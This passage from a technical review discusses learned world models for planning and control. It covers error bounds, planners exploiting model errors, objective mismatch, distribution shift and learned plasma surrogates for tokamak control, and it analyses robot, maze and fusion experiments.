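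$$B = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\big[1-(1-\delta)^k\big] = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

Now suppose that the model reverses $\pi$ and $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Adding the two inequalities in the definition and regrouping the terms gives

$$\big[J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) - J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi)\big] + \big[J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi') - J_{\mathcal T}(\pi')\big] > 2\varepsilon.$$

Each bracket compares one policy's return in reality and in the model, so neither can exceed $B$. A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ thus requires $B > \varepsilon$. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving the resulting quadratic equation for $h$ gives the *safe horizon*:

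$$H = m + \sqrt{m^2 + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}, \qquad\text{where } m = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the reward from one perfect step, this simplifies to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.001, only triples the horizon to about 33 steps.

That slow growth comes partly from fixing the tolerance at 1. The highest possible return rises with the horizon, so a fixed tolerance becomes a smaller fraction of that return. If the designer instead accepts reversals worth up to 10% of the highest possible return, the same bound allows 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and 112 steps for an error of 0.001.

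The formula is exact for the worst case. Suppose a machine earns 1 point for every step it runs. One button keeps it running and another has a 1% chance per step of stopping it permanently, but the model swaps their effects. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button returns 11 points and always pressing the risky one returns 10. The model therefore swaps two returns that differ by exactly 1 point, and the difference would be larger at any longer horizon.

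Most errors are much less damaging than swapped buttons, so a guarantee against the worst case requires far shorter horizons than most models need. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with actual reversals in a three-state environment with a discount factor of 0.9, where no return can exceed 10. One model had an error of 0.81, a largest reversal of 0.66 and a bound of 8.79. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35, and a bound of 8.52. A third, with an error of 0.14, produced no reversals among the policies compared, but its bound was still 5.58.

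Test data also cannot establish the error $\delta$, because it is a maximum over every state and action, including ones that nobody has recorded. Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose the house will certainly be at 20.0 °C and the model predicts 20.1 °C with certainty. The total variation error is then 1, the largest possible, just as it would be if the model had predicted 40 °C, and the formula allows a horizon of only 2 steps for $\varepsilon = 1$. The result is therefore more useful for understanding how the horizon should shrink as errors grow than for setting the horizon of a real controller.

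### Missed grasps that the model counted as successes

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, traced failures of a simulated robot arm to one model error. The arm had to pick up a cube and place it at a goal 25 time steps away, using only camera images. Its planner, RP1, was a small neural network that revised a plan eight times, using the predicted remaining distance to the goal and the gradient of that prediction. RP1 was trained entirely inside a world model that stayed fixed during training. Sommer and Schilling tested it with LeWM and PLDM, both of which predict in a compressed space.

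When they inspected the failures, they found that LeWM predicted successful grasps, with the cube attached to the arm, even where the gripper had missed. An inaccurate grasp could therefore score as well as an accurate one, which left RP1 with no signal for learning the difference. A better search procedure would not have helped, because the model rated these plans highly.

The repair followed the cycle of Sutton's Dyna. Sommer and Schilling let the trained planners act in the simulator and recorded 3,600 episodes, including the failures. They mixed these in equal parts with the original expert demonstrations, trained the world model further on the mixture, and then retrained RP1. An arm that does nothing at all already counts as successful in 56% of episodes, so they also reported how much of the remaining 44 points each planner gained:

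| World model | Success before | Success after | Share of possible gain, before | Share of possible gain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

With PLDM, the failure rate fell by more than half. The improvement with LeWM is less certain because it was 2.3 percentage points, or three or four episodes in a test of 150, although Sommer and Schilling also observed far fewer imagined grasps. PLDM needed two rounds of retraining. It scored 83% after the first and 90% after the second on the episodes used to choose between rounds, while LeWM gained nothing from a second round. The new episodes added data as well as failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the failures themselves helped. Sommer and Schilling note that retraining reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

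Other robot models also overpredict success. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how five policies of different quality performed in two video models and in a physics simulator. Both video models overstated the success rates, which the paper takes as a sign that they had partly overfitted to successful examples.

*ProWorld* (2026) tests the effect of adding failure data more directly, by comparing the model's predictions with real robot results. On the line relating real to predicted success rates, a policy that always failed in reality had a predicted success rate of 18% before the failure data was added and 11% afterward. For a policy with a real success rate of 20%, the predicted rate fell from about 34% to 27%. Someone using such a model to screen policies would still overestimate the weak ones.

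### Small gaps in Dream-MPC

A planner can optimise directly against a learned model without visibly exploiting its errors. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) built an MPC planner that takes five candidate plans from a learned policy and adjusts each with one gradient step towards a higher predicted return. They tested it with a Dreamer world model and 15-step rollouts on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a single motor has to swing up a two-link pendulum. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly across three training runs with ten test episodes each.

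Spieler and Behnke think this is probably because the rollouts are short and the planner starts again from a new observation at every step. Both explanations fit the theory above. Another possible explanation is that Dream-MPC has far fewer chances to come across an overrated plan. With five candidates and one adjustment, it makes 75 single-step predictions per decision, while a sampling planner in the same comparison makes 120,000. The experiment covers only one task and doesn't test these explanations separately. Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other environments may be less accurate.

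A small gap between predicted and actual return also does not show that the model ranks plans correctly, because the comparison includes only the plans that the controller carried out, not those it rejected. In a separate analysis of Dog Run, a task with 38 action variables, Spieler and Behnke used a TD-MPC2 agent that had trained without its planner to estimate the value of episodes from a much better policy. The estimates were far too low and nearly the same for every episode, so they could not have guided a planner towards the best ones. Training with a sampling planner, which tries many random action sequences, made the errors much smaller. A wide search can therefore help to correct a model during training, but once the model is fixed, it increases the risk of picking an overrated plan.

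When Spieler and Behnke lengthened the planning horizon or added optimisation steps, performance fell in some environments. They suggest this may be because the model is inaccurate, especially beyond the horizon used in its training.

### Why an accurate model can still choose badly

Engineers usually train a world model to keep its average prediction error low and then use it to choose between plans. Researchers call the difference between these two aims *objective mismatch*. Suppose three heating schedules would cost 10, 12 and 14 euros. One model predicts 15, 17 and 19, and another predicts 12, 11 and 14. The second model has a much lower mean squared error (1.7, compared with 25), but a planner using it would choose the 12-euro schedule, whereas a planner using the first would choose the 10-euro one.

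A model's average error over recorded data gives more weight to common situations than to rare ones, and to large image features than to small ones. The moment when a gripper touches or misses a cube takes up few frames and few pixels, so a model can predict it wrongly with little increase in average error, even though the plan's success depends on that moment.

Even perfect prediction does not always lead to good decisions. Planners that use LeWM usually score a plan by the straight-line distance between the predicted final state and the goal in the compressed space. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction does not make this distance meaningful. For example, one goal might lie 1 unit from the current state along the first axis, and another 1 unit away along the second. Stretching the first axis tenfold in both the encoder and the predictor leaves every prediction as accurate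 as before, but makes the first goal ten times as far away as the second. Stretching the second axis instead makes the second goal ten times as far away as the first.

The effect is large in their navigation task, where a straight line between two rooms may run through a wall. When the goal was 100 steps away, a sampling planner using LeWM reached it in 13% of episodes if it scored plans by straight-line distance. With the same world model and a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining, it reached the goal in 73%. But learned estimates also have errors, and on a task with a two-joint arm, the same change lowered the planner's success rate from 99% to 88%.

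One response to objective mismatch is to ask less of the model. Under the principle of *value equivalence*, which Christopher Grimm and others proposed in 2020, a model only has to give the same results as reality in the calculations used for planning. The central calculation is the *Bellman update*, which estimates the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

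$$v_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies $\pi$ and value functions $v$ if they always produce the same Bellman update. Suppose an action leads to state X with probability 0.9 and to state Y with probability 0.1, and the model swaps these probabilities. If X and Y are both worth 5 points, the average is 5 either way, so the total variation error of 0.8 has no effect on the decision.

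The equivalence holds only while the values stay the same. If Y later becomes worth nothing, the true average is 4.5 but the model's is 0.5. A value-equivalent model is therefore risky when the task or reward may change. MuZero is a practical example of this approach, since it learns only the quantities its search needs. TD-MPC2 takes a middle course, training its model to predict the next compressed state as well as rewards and values, but not to reconstruct observations.

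### Visual quality and task success

Objective mismatch is easy to observe in video models because people tend to judge them by how realistic their output looks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested these models by the success of the agents that used them. In each of four kinds of simulated task, an existing policy proposed several plans, the video model predicted the result of each, and a scoring step chose one to carry out. The agent then made a new observation and repeated the process.

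In one of the tasks, an agent moved through a building to identify an object that was partly hidden or seen at a difficult angle. A vision-language model without a world model succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes. Adding Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, raised this to 58.3%. Further training on recorded actions and the views that followed them raised Wan2.1's score to 62.6%. The same training let SVD, with only 1.5 billion parameters, reach 61.0% and outperform the original Wan2.1. But Runway Gen4, a commercial generator without this extra training, scored highest at 64.8%.

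Across models, visual appeal was a poor guide to success. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a better guide in what they call controllability, which they measured by how closely the predicted view matched the view the agent would really have had after the action. Because controllability is a form of prediction accuracy, their result is evidence against judging a model by how attractive its images are, but not against measuring whether its predictions are right.

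More search helped in this setting. When the agent using SVD generated an average of 11 predictions per episode instead of 3, its success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. With so few predictions, the benefit of considering more options apparently outweighed the greater risk of choosing an overrated one.

The models helped least in robotic manipulation, where contact matters. The vision-language model succeeded in 44.5% of episodes by itself and in 46.5% with the best video model. None of the video models without extra training improved on 44.5%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of modelling contact and the motion of the arm. A weaker starting policy gained much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the value of a world model also depends on how good the proposed plans already are.

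The benchmark by Shang and colleagues also suggests that video quality is a weak guide to usefulness in planning, though the evidence is weaker than its headline figures imply. They combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for 14 models. The score correlated at 0.825 with human judgements of the videos but only at 0.360 with success when the models planned a robot's actions. However, they tested only six models as planners, on two tasks, which is too few to distinguish a weak correlation from a fairly strong one. The planning results are clearer. No model exceeded 20% success on one task or 35% on the other, while a policy trained on real examples reached 77% and 66%. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, also concludes that visual plausibility is a weak proxy for usefulness in control, but it draws on these same two benchmarks.

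Judging a model by how well it ranks policies addresses the mismatch more directly, but the result may not carry over to new conditions. The video model Ctrl-World closely tracked the simulator's results for the five policies that Shang and colleagues tested. *ProWorld* evaluated Ctrl-World on 12 combinations of policy and task with real robots and reported a correlation of only 0.33 between predicted and real success rates, compared with 0.95 for the paper's own model.

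## What happens when the inputs differ from the training data?

Distribution shift makes each prediction less accurate and can also make existing errors grow faster. The bound on rollout error derived earlier doesn't capture this, because it uses the same one-step error $\varepsilon$ everywhere, while the actual error depends on how far the model's input lies from its training data. A revised bound shows how large the effect could be. Almost all the experiments that test it use simulated blocks, robot arms and mazes.

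### A bound that includes shift

Suppose the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ on the training data and rises by at most $\kappa$ for each unit of distance from that data. If the house records cover indoor temperatures from 18 to 21 °C and $\kappa = 0.1$, the error in the hourly prediction can grow by up to 0.1 °C for every degree outside that range.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) derives this rule from the triangle inequality. Let $d(x) = \hat f(x) - f(x)$ be the model's error at input $x$, and let $\bar x$ be the nearest training input. Then

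$$\lVert d(x)\rVert \le \lVert d(\bar x)\rVert + \lVert d(x) - d(\bar x)\rVert \le \varepsilon + \kappa\,\lVert x - \bar x\rVert .$$

Here $\kappa$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error $d$.

Let $D$ be the distance between the true state and the training data. During a rollout, the predicted state is $e_k$ away from the true one, so it is at most $D + e_k$ away from the data, and the one-step error there is at most $\varepsilon + \kappa(D + e_k)$. With $L$ as the real system's amplification of differences, the recursion becomes

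$$e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \varepsilon + \kappa(D + e_k) = (L+\kappa)\,e_k + \varepsilon + \kappa D .$$

For $L = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is:

| Steps | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 0.1$, $D = 0$ | $\kappa = 0.1$, $D = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 2.1 | 12.6 |

With $D = 0$, the true inputs haven't moved, but the bound after 50 steps is still eleven times higher than with $\kappa = 0$. The rollout's own errors carry the predicted states away from the training data, where the model is less accurate. This raises the multiplier from 0.95 to 1.05, so errors that would have died out now grow. Moving the true inputs by 0.5 increases the bound by another factor of six. The multiplier reaches 1 at $\kappa = 0.05$, and below that value the bound levels off at $(\varepsilon + \kappa D)/(1 - L - \kappa)$.

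The calculation assumes that the true rule stays the same, that $L$ and $D$ are constant, and that every error points in the worst direction. It also leaves out unfamiliar actions, which would increase the distance from the data. The value of $\kappa$ is the hardest assumption to check because it describes the error where there are no training examples. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* estimates $\kappa$ from samples, so its guarantees hold only with some probability. It also keeps the planner within a "trusted domain" near the data. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) extends this kind of bound to the distance the real system can stray from its planned path.

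Real errors can't grow exponentially forever. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), for example, the encoder and predictor normalise their outputs, which puts a fixed limit on the prediction error. The figure of 12.6 is therefore a worst case under these assumptions rather than a forecast.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found evidence that errors rise where data are sparse. They tested LeWM on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. They divided the workspace into 64 squares and counted how often the training data placed the block in each. LeWM's one-step errors in the block's position were larger in poorly covered areas than in well-covered ones. It also succeeded less often when the block started in a poorly covered area, in 80% of episodes compared with 100%. In a longer test, the gap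 in success rates was 18 percentage points, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2 to 39. The poorly covered squares also lie mostly near the edges, where pushing may be harder for other reasons.

Cheung and He then trained the model further on a sample in which poorly covered positions made up 44% of the examples instead of 27%. This produced no detectable improvement in planning. However, resampling only repeats existing records, so it cannot reduce the distance between a new input and the nearest training example.

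### When the controller causes the shift

Covariate shift increases $D$. More data of the same kind can fix this, provided the logs eventually include the missing conditions, such as a night at −15 °C.

Dynamics shift raises the one-step error even when $D = 0$. Correcting this error requires data collected after the change, such as new records from the house with the insulated loft.

In policy-induced shift, $D$ depends on the model's own errors, because a wrong prediction can lead the planner to take an unusual action, which leads to a state where the predictions are worse. Suppose the people in a house would open the windows above 23 °C, but the old thermostat never let the temperature rise above 21 °C. The training data don't include this behavior, so the model predicts that heating the house to 26 °C overnight is a cheap way to store warmth. The planner turns the heater up, the house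 passes 23 °C and the windows open. The temperature then falls short of the prediction, and the planner responds with more heat.

MPC only partly corrects this. Each new measurement resets the rollout error $e_k$ to zero, but it doesn't bring the house back into the range of the training data, so the next prediction can still be wrong by $\varepsilon + \kappa D$.

A simple calculation shows when the loop runs away. Suppose that the system keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its distance from the data at each step, and that each unit of prediction error leads to an action that pushes it $\alpha$ units further away. If the one-step error is as large as the bound allows,

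$$D_{t+1} = \rho D_t + \alpha(\varepsilon + \kappa D_t) = (\rho + \alpha\kappa)\,D_t + \alpha\varepsilon .$$

When $\rho = 0.9$, $\alpha = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $D$ starts at 0, the distance settles at 0.2 if the model is equally accurate everywhere ($\kappa = 0$). If $\kappa = 0.1$, the distance reaches 3.3 after 30 steps and keeps growing.

No amount of additional data from the old thermostat would help, because it never heats the house to 26 °C. The data have to come from the new controller or from deliberate trials in the same temperature range. This is why the robot-arm planner RP1 was retrained on episodes it had produced itself.

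TD-MPC2 performed poorly without such data. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained it on a fixed set of expert demonstrations in *stable-worldmodel*, a test platform from the team behind LeWM. It succeeded in 12% of PushT episodes, while LeWM reached 94% with the same data. A plot of TD-MPC2's internal states shows its trajectories quickly leaving the region that the expert data cover. Maes and colleagues conjecture that it chose unfamiliar actions whose results it predicted wrongly. A programming error is unlikely, because the same code performed well when it could collect new data as it learned. But those tests used other tasks, so they don't prove that the drift caused the failures on PushT.

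The shift can begin during planning, before the controller acts. *Skill-JEPA* points out that a planner may consider action sequences that are rare in the training data, and that the model's unreliable predictions then affect how the planner ranks the candidates. The paper bounds this error for one prediction step and for the planner's first set of candidates. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner concentrates its search on high-scoring candidates.

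### The *stable-worldmodel* tests

Maes and colleagues also tested three world models under distribution shift on PushT. LeWM and PLDM learn their own image encoders, while DINO-WM uses a frozen one. In each episode, the planner had 50 steps to reach a state that came 25 steps after the starting point in a recorded trajectory.

They compared four levels of shift, with 256 trajectories at each:

1. Expert trajectories from the training data.
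2. Expert trajectories held out of training.
3. Trajectories produced by random actions.
4. Random trajectories with colour, shape, size, background and other properties all changed.

They also changed one property at a time, using random trajectories. The success rates were:

| Test condition | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories, nothing changed | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random trajectories, nothing changed | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
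| Agent colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Agent shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The second row is the right baseline for the changed properties. Compared with its result on expert trajectories, LeWM appears to lose 88 points when the background colour changes, but 43 of those come from the switch to random trajectories. DINO-WM lost 72 points from that switch alone and at most 10 more from any colour change. Small differences in the table mean little. The rates for changed properties are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes each. With that many episodes, a measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

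LeWM appears to rely on contrast between colours. Its success rate stayed high when the background was close to white or a shade of green, the colour of the target, but collapsed when the background was a strong red, blue or purple. Because the physics of pushing was the same in every case, the colour changes are covariate shift, and the errors begin when the encoder converts the image into an internal state.

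Changing the block's shape is harder to classify because the type of shift depends on the model's inputs. A new shape alters how the block moves when the agent touches it. If the inputs include only the block's position and angle, this is dynamics shift. If they also include its shape, the model could learn one rule for many shapes, so a new shape is covariate shift, and training on more shapes could help.

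In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on four block shapes and found that its success rate fell substantially on three new ones. Updating the model during use nearly doubled its success rate on the new shapes. But in a maze, a model that was not updated still performed well when they cut the moving object's mass to a fifth or increased its damping twentyfold. They suggest that the three most recent frames, which the model receives as input, may reveal how the object now moves. A change in the physics may therefore do little harm if the model's recent inputs contain enough information about it.

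Other tests show that sensitivity to appearance depends on the encoder. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, also changed the appearance of objects in PushT. LeWM's success rate collapsed, while DINO-WM's fell only moderately. DINO-WM's scores in the table were already low before any colour changed, and both studies find that colour changes lower its scores less than LeWM's. Nazirjonov and colleagues also found that every model failed when the shape of an object changed, which they attribute to the new contact dynamics.

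*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared frozen encoders on simulated robot-arm tasks, pairing them with the same type of predictor. Only models with V-JEPA encoders, which are trained to predict missing parts of videos in a compressed space, could still plan when the images were degraded. On a task absent from the predictors' training data, the V-JEPA models kept about 90% of their usual success rate. A model with another video encoder, VideoPrism, completed 5 of 40 episodes, and one with VideoMAEv2 completed none. The sharp drops in *stable-worldmodel* therefore don't occur in all world models.

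### Do unfamiliar inputs or large errors cause the failures?

In the four-level test, average prediction error increased with the amount of shift. But at each level, the prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped with both LeWM and PLDM. Maes and colleagues infer that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure.

The overlap doesn't establish this. Going from expert to random trajectories made the inputs less familiar, increased the errors and lowered the success rate all at once, so comparing levels cannot separate the causes. Comparing plans within a level doesn't favour unfamiliarity either, because the study assigns every trajectory at a level the same degree of shift, which cannot explain why some plans succeeded and others failed.

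An alternative explanation is objective mismatch, meaning that average error also counts mistakes that don't affect the plan. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing the state matter to the task, and the other six describe irrelevant things, such as a wandering object. They made models by adding noise to the predictions of the true transition rule. The agent succeeded in 97% of episodes using a model with noise only in the irrelevant numbers, but in 37% using one with noise mainly in the relevant numbers. The two models' total errors differed by only about 1%.

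These two models had no training data, so unfamiliar inputs could not have caused the difference. Across 55 models, including seven learned ones, success had a rank correlation of −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers, but only −0.25 with total error. The overlap in *stable-worldmodel* could have the same cause. On PushT, an error in the block's angle probably matters more than an equally large error elsewhere in the compressed state.

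The way a planner scores candidate plans can also cause failures, even without prediction errors or unfamiliar inputs. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so every prediction was exact. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% when the distance to the target increased from five steps to twenty. The planner chose the plan that came closest to the target within five steps, even when the right route required a detour. This problem is less likely in *stable-worldmodel*, where the rollouts covered the full 25 steps to the goal.

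The inference is more convincing for changes in appearance. If a new colour causes the encoder to misplace the block in every frame, the predicted and observed internal states can both be wrong about the scene but agree closely, giving a small measured prediction error. The plan could still fail because the input was unfamiliar.

On familiar inputs, models with smaller prediction errors plan better in some comparisons. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of LeWM on navigation between two rooms. Their one-step errors were 83%, 41% and 12% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. With goals 25 steps away, success rates rose as error fell, from 78% to 84% to 94%. With more distant goals and a limit of 50 steps, the rates were 54%, 12% and 20%, so the model with the largest error did best.

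Cheung and He found a similar limit on PushT. One extra round of training cut LeWM's one-step error by 32% and raised its success rate from 90% to 94%. The error kept falling over the next four rounds, but across the 15 model versions saved after the first round, it was almost uncorrelated with success (correlation −0.01).

Together, these results support the conclusion that average prediction error is a poor guide to which plans will fail, but not the broader conclusion that Maes and colleagues draw. To test their explanation, an experimenter would have to vary the familiarity of the inputs separately from the errors in decision-relevant variables.

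### Planning in unfamiliar mazes

Unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to failure. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained PLDM on some maze layouts and tested it on others. Each maze was a four-by-four grid of walls and open cells. The training data came from random actions and always totaled one million transitions, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. At test time, PLDM received an overhead view of the new maze and the moving object's velocity, and planned a route to a goal at least three cells away.

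The PLDM experiments measured the distance between a test layout and the training data as the smallest number of cells that would have to change to turn the test layout into one of the training layouts. Models trained on five layouts were tested in 25 trials at each distance. PLDM kept succeeding as the distance increased, while the five methods that learned a policy without a world model all got worse. All six methods had succeeded in at least 97% of trials when trained and tested on a single layout. In a separate test of its design, PLDM with five training layouts succeeded in 98.7% of trials.

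This result doesn't contradict the revised bound, because $D$ may stay small even when many cells have changed. PLDM's network processes small patches of the image in the same way wherever they appear, and each patch of an unfamiliar maze may closely resemble patches in the training data. The true rule is also local, since only nearby walls affect the object's movement. The experiment doesn't test this explanation separately.

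With only 25 trials at each distance, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate slightly below 90%. The experiment covers only navigation, and new walls don't change how the object responds to a push.

In another test by Sobal and colleagues, a gap in the data lowered the success rate much more, even though the map was familiar. They trained PLDM on movements within two rooms but removed every trajectory that passed through the door between them. The door was a small part of the environment, but every successful plan to reach the other room had to go through it. PLDM reached goals there 34.4% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model whose data included the door.

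### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone can also cause distribution shift on purpose, for example by altering a sensor reading or a camera image. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accidental and deliberate errors can spread in the same way, from the observation to the internal state, then to the prediction and the action. Engineers still need to distinguish the causes, because a faulty sensor and an attack require different fixes.

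The revised bound applies to both accidental changes and attacks, but it describes attacks better. Accidental changes are rarely in the worst possible direction, whereas an attacker can search for the small change that does the most harm. A model that tolerates random noise may therefore still be vulnerable to a deliberate change of the same size.

A recurrent model carries its internal state from one step to the next, so a single altered input can keep affecting it at later steps. As with rollout errors, a disturbance of size $\delta$ is at most $L^k\delta$ after $k$ steps. This bound halves about every 14 steps when $L = 0.95$, and at every step when $L = 0.5$.

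Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, altered one input to a small recurrent network and left the later inputs unchanged. The disturbance was strongest at the first step, faded quickly and had almost vanished by the tenth. In a version with random internal states, the disturbance started weaker but lasted longer. In a limited check on a DreamerV3 model, the effect was also concentrated in the early steps.

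The small network had random, untrained weights, so these results don't show how long a disturbance would last in a working controller. A model trained to remember an obstacle after it disappears from view might retain false information about it for just as long. The physical effects can also outlast the disturbance in the model's memory, because the controller may already have acted on the false reading.

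## What has fusion research found about learned plasma models?

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines a hot plasma with magnetic fields. Its magnetic controller reads the sensors about once a millisecond and sets the voltages of the magnet coils to keep the plasma's current, position and shape on target. Other controllers adjust heating and gas to manage temperature or rotation. If control fails, the plasma can collapse in a *disruption*, which may damage the machine, so a control policy can't be trained on the device by trial and error. It can be trained in a physics simulator instead, but *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can take hours, while the planned ITER tokamak should be able to start a new discharge (one run of the machine) in as little as 30 minutes. Simulators are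 also unreliable for some quantities, such as how temperature and rotation vary from the plasma's core to its edge. Several groups have therefore trained world models on records of past discharges.

Fusion researchers mostly use learned plasma models to train policies rather than to plan. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) that a sampling planner would need hundreds or thousands of rollouts at every control step, which takes too long on a tokamak. Time on real machines is scarce, so much of the evidence comes from physics simulators and the rest from a small number of discharges.

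### Data coverage and prediction error

Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) made the most controlled comparison, in *From Forecasting to Feedback*. Instead of a real tokamak, they used FGE, a physics solver they had calibrated to one discharge of EXL-50U, a tokamak in China. They could reset and rerun the solver as often as they liked, so they could compare each learned surrogate with the exact system it imitated.

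They collected four datasets in a 2×2 design that varied the physics and the target for the plasma current. Four plasma parameters either kept their nominal values or varied by up to 30%, and the target current either stayed at 495 kiloamperes (kA) or ramped from there to a value between 200 and 700 kA. They trained four surrogates on each dataset, using 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 rollouts, for a total of 16. Each surrogate predicts the next millisecond from the previous 30, and its training penalised errors over ten-step rollouts.

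Shi and colleagues then measured rollout errors on new data from all four conditions, scaling each quantity by its typical variation. Increasing the narrowest dataset (nominal physics, fixed current) from 500 to 5,000 rollouts cut the surrogate's error in the condition it was trained on from 0.345 to 0.135, but raised its average error in the other three from 0.960 to 1.060. Only the surrogate trained on data that varied both factors had a lower average error across all four conditions after every increase in dataset size. Its average error fell from 0.528 to 0.381.

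Training on variation in either the current or the physics did not help when the other changed. With 5,000 rollouts, the surrogate trained on varied currents had an error of 1.100 when only the physics changed, almost the same as the narrow surrogate's 1.098. The surrogate trained on varied physics did worse than the narrow one when only the current changed (1.400 against 0.935). Adding current ramps to the narrow data cut the error on ramps from 0.935 to 0.124, but raised the error in the familiar fixed-current condition from 0.135 to 0.380.

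The effect of varying the physics is harder to judge because only the surrogates trained on varied physics received the physics parameters as inputs. Any difference in performance could therefore come from the broader data or from the different type of model. The effect of the current ramps is easier to isolate, because one can compare datasets with and without ramps for the same type of model. In both cases, a broad rollout also contains more varied information than a narrow one, so datasets with the same number of rollouts don't contain the same amount of information.

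### Policies transferred to the physics solver

Shi and colleagues next trained a policy in each of the four largest surrogates, froze it and ran it in FGE. Each policy had to move the current from 495 kA to 400, 500 or 600 kA while holding the plasma's shape, under nominal or altered physics, for a total of six conditions. Each run lasted 400 one-millisecond steps unless the solver stopped it early.

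| Surrogate's training data | Mean prediction error | Runs completed | Mean run length | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal physics, fixed current | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% |
| Varied physics, fixed current | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Nominal physics, varied current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Both varied | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

Three policies each completed 83.3% of their runs, and of these, the one from the most accurate surrogate had the shortest average run. This looks like objective mismatch, but the evidence is weak. Each policy failed only once, so their average run lengths differ only because the failures came at different steps (377, 273 and 173). The least accurate surrogate also produced the policy that completed the fewest runs, as one would expect if prediction error matters.

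The narrow-data policy failed even on the task closest to its training data, 500 kA under nominal physics, where the solver stopped it at step 374. Its surrogate had the lowest error of the four in that condition. However, Shi and colleagues had measured that error on trajectories from the controller that collected the data, and the new policy may have reached different states, which would be policy-induced shift. They could not confirm this, because they could not tell from the termination step whether the current, the plasma's boundary or a voltage limit caused the failure.

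All five failures occurred under nominal physics, and all 12 runs under altered physics finished. The altered parameters may have made the plasma easier to control, but Shi and colleagues ran each condition only once.

They also trained a second policy in each surrogate with random noise added to its actions, a common method for making policies more robust. These policies completed only 5 of 24 runs, compared with 19 of 24 for those trained without noise, and their average run length was 208 steps instead of 373. With the narrow surrogate, none of their runs lasted longer than 33 steps. The noise may have pushed the training rollouts into states that the surrogates predict badly, or it may have been too strong for the policy to learn the task. Shi and colleagues tried only one noise setting.

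Each combination of surrogate and training method was represented by only one trained policy, so another training run could change how the policies rank. None of the eight policies ran on hardware, and FGE only approximates EXL-50U.

### Two controllers on real plasmas

Shi and colleagues also motivate their study with a real discharge, number 10311. A conventional PID controller, which computes its corrections from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, handed over to a learned controller at 1.6 seconds, and the plasma then drifted. Alongside this discharge, they show a learned model that tracked a recorded trajectory for 1,314 steps and a controller that stayed within tolerance in a surrogate. They do not name the device or identify the cause of the drift, and they exclude the discharge from their controlled comparison. The discharge is therefore an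 example of a learned controller going wrong on a real machine, but it can't establish that model error was responsible.

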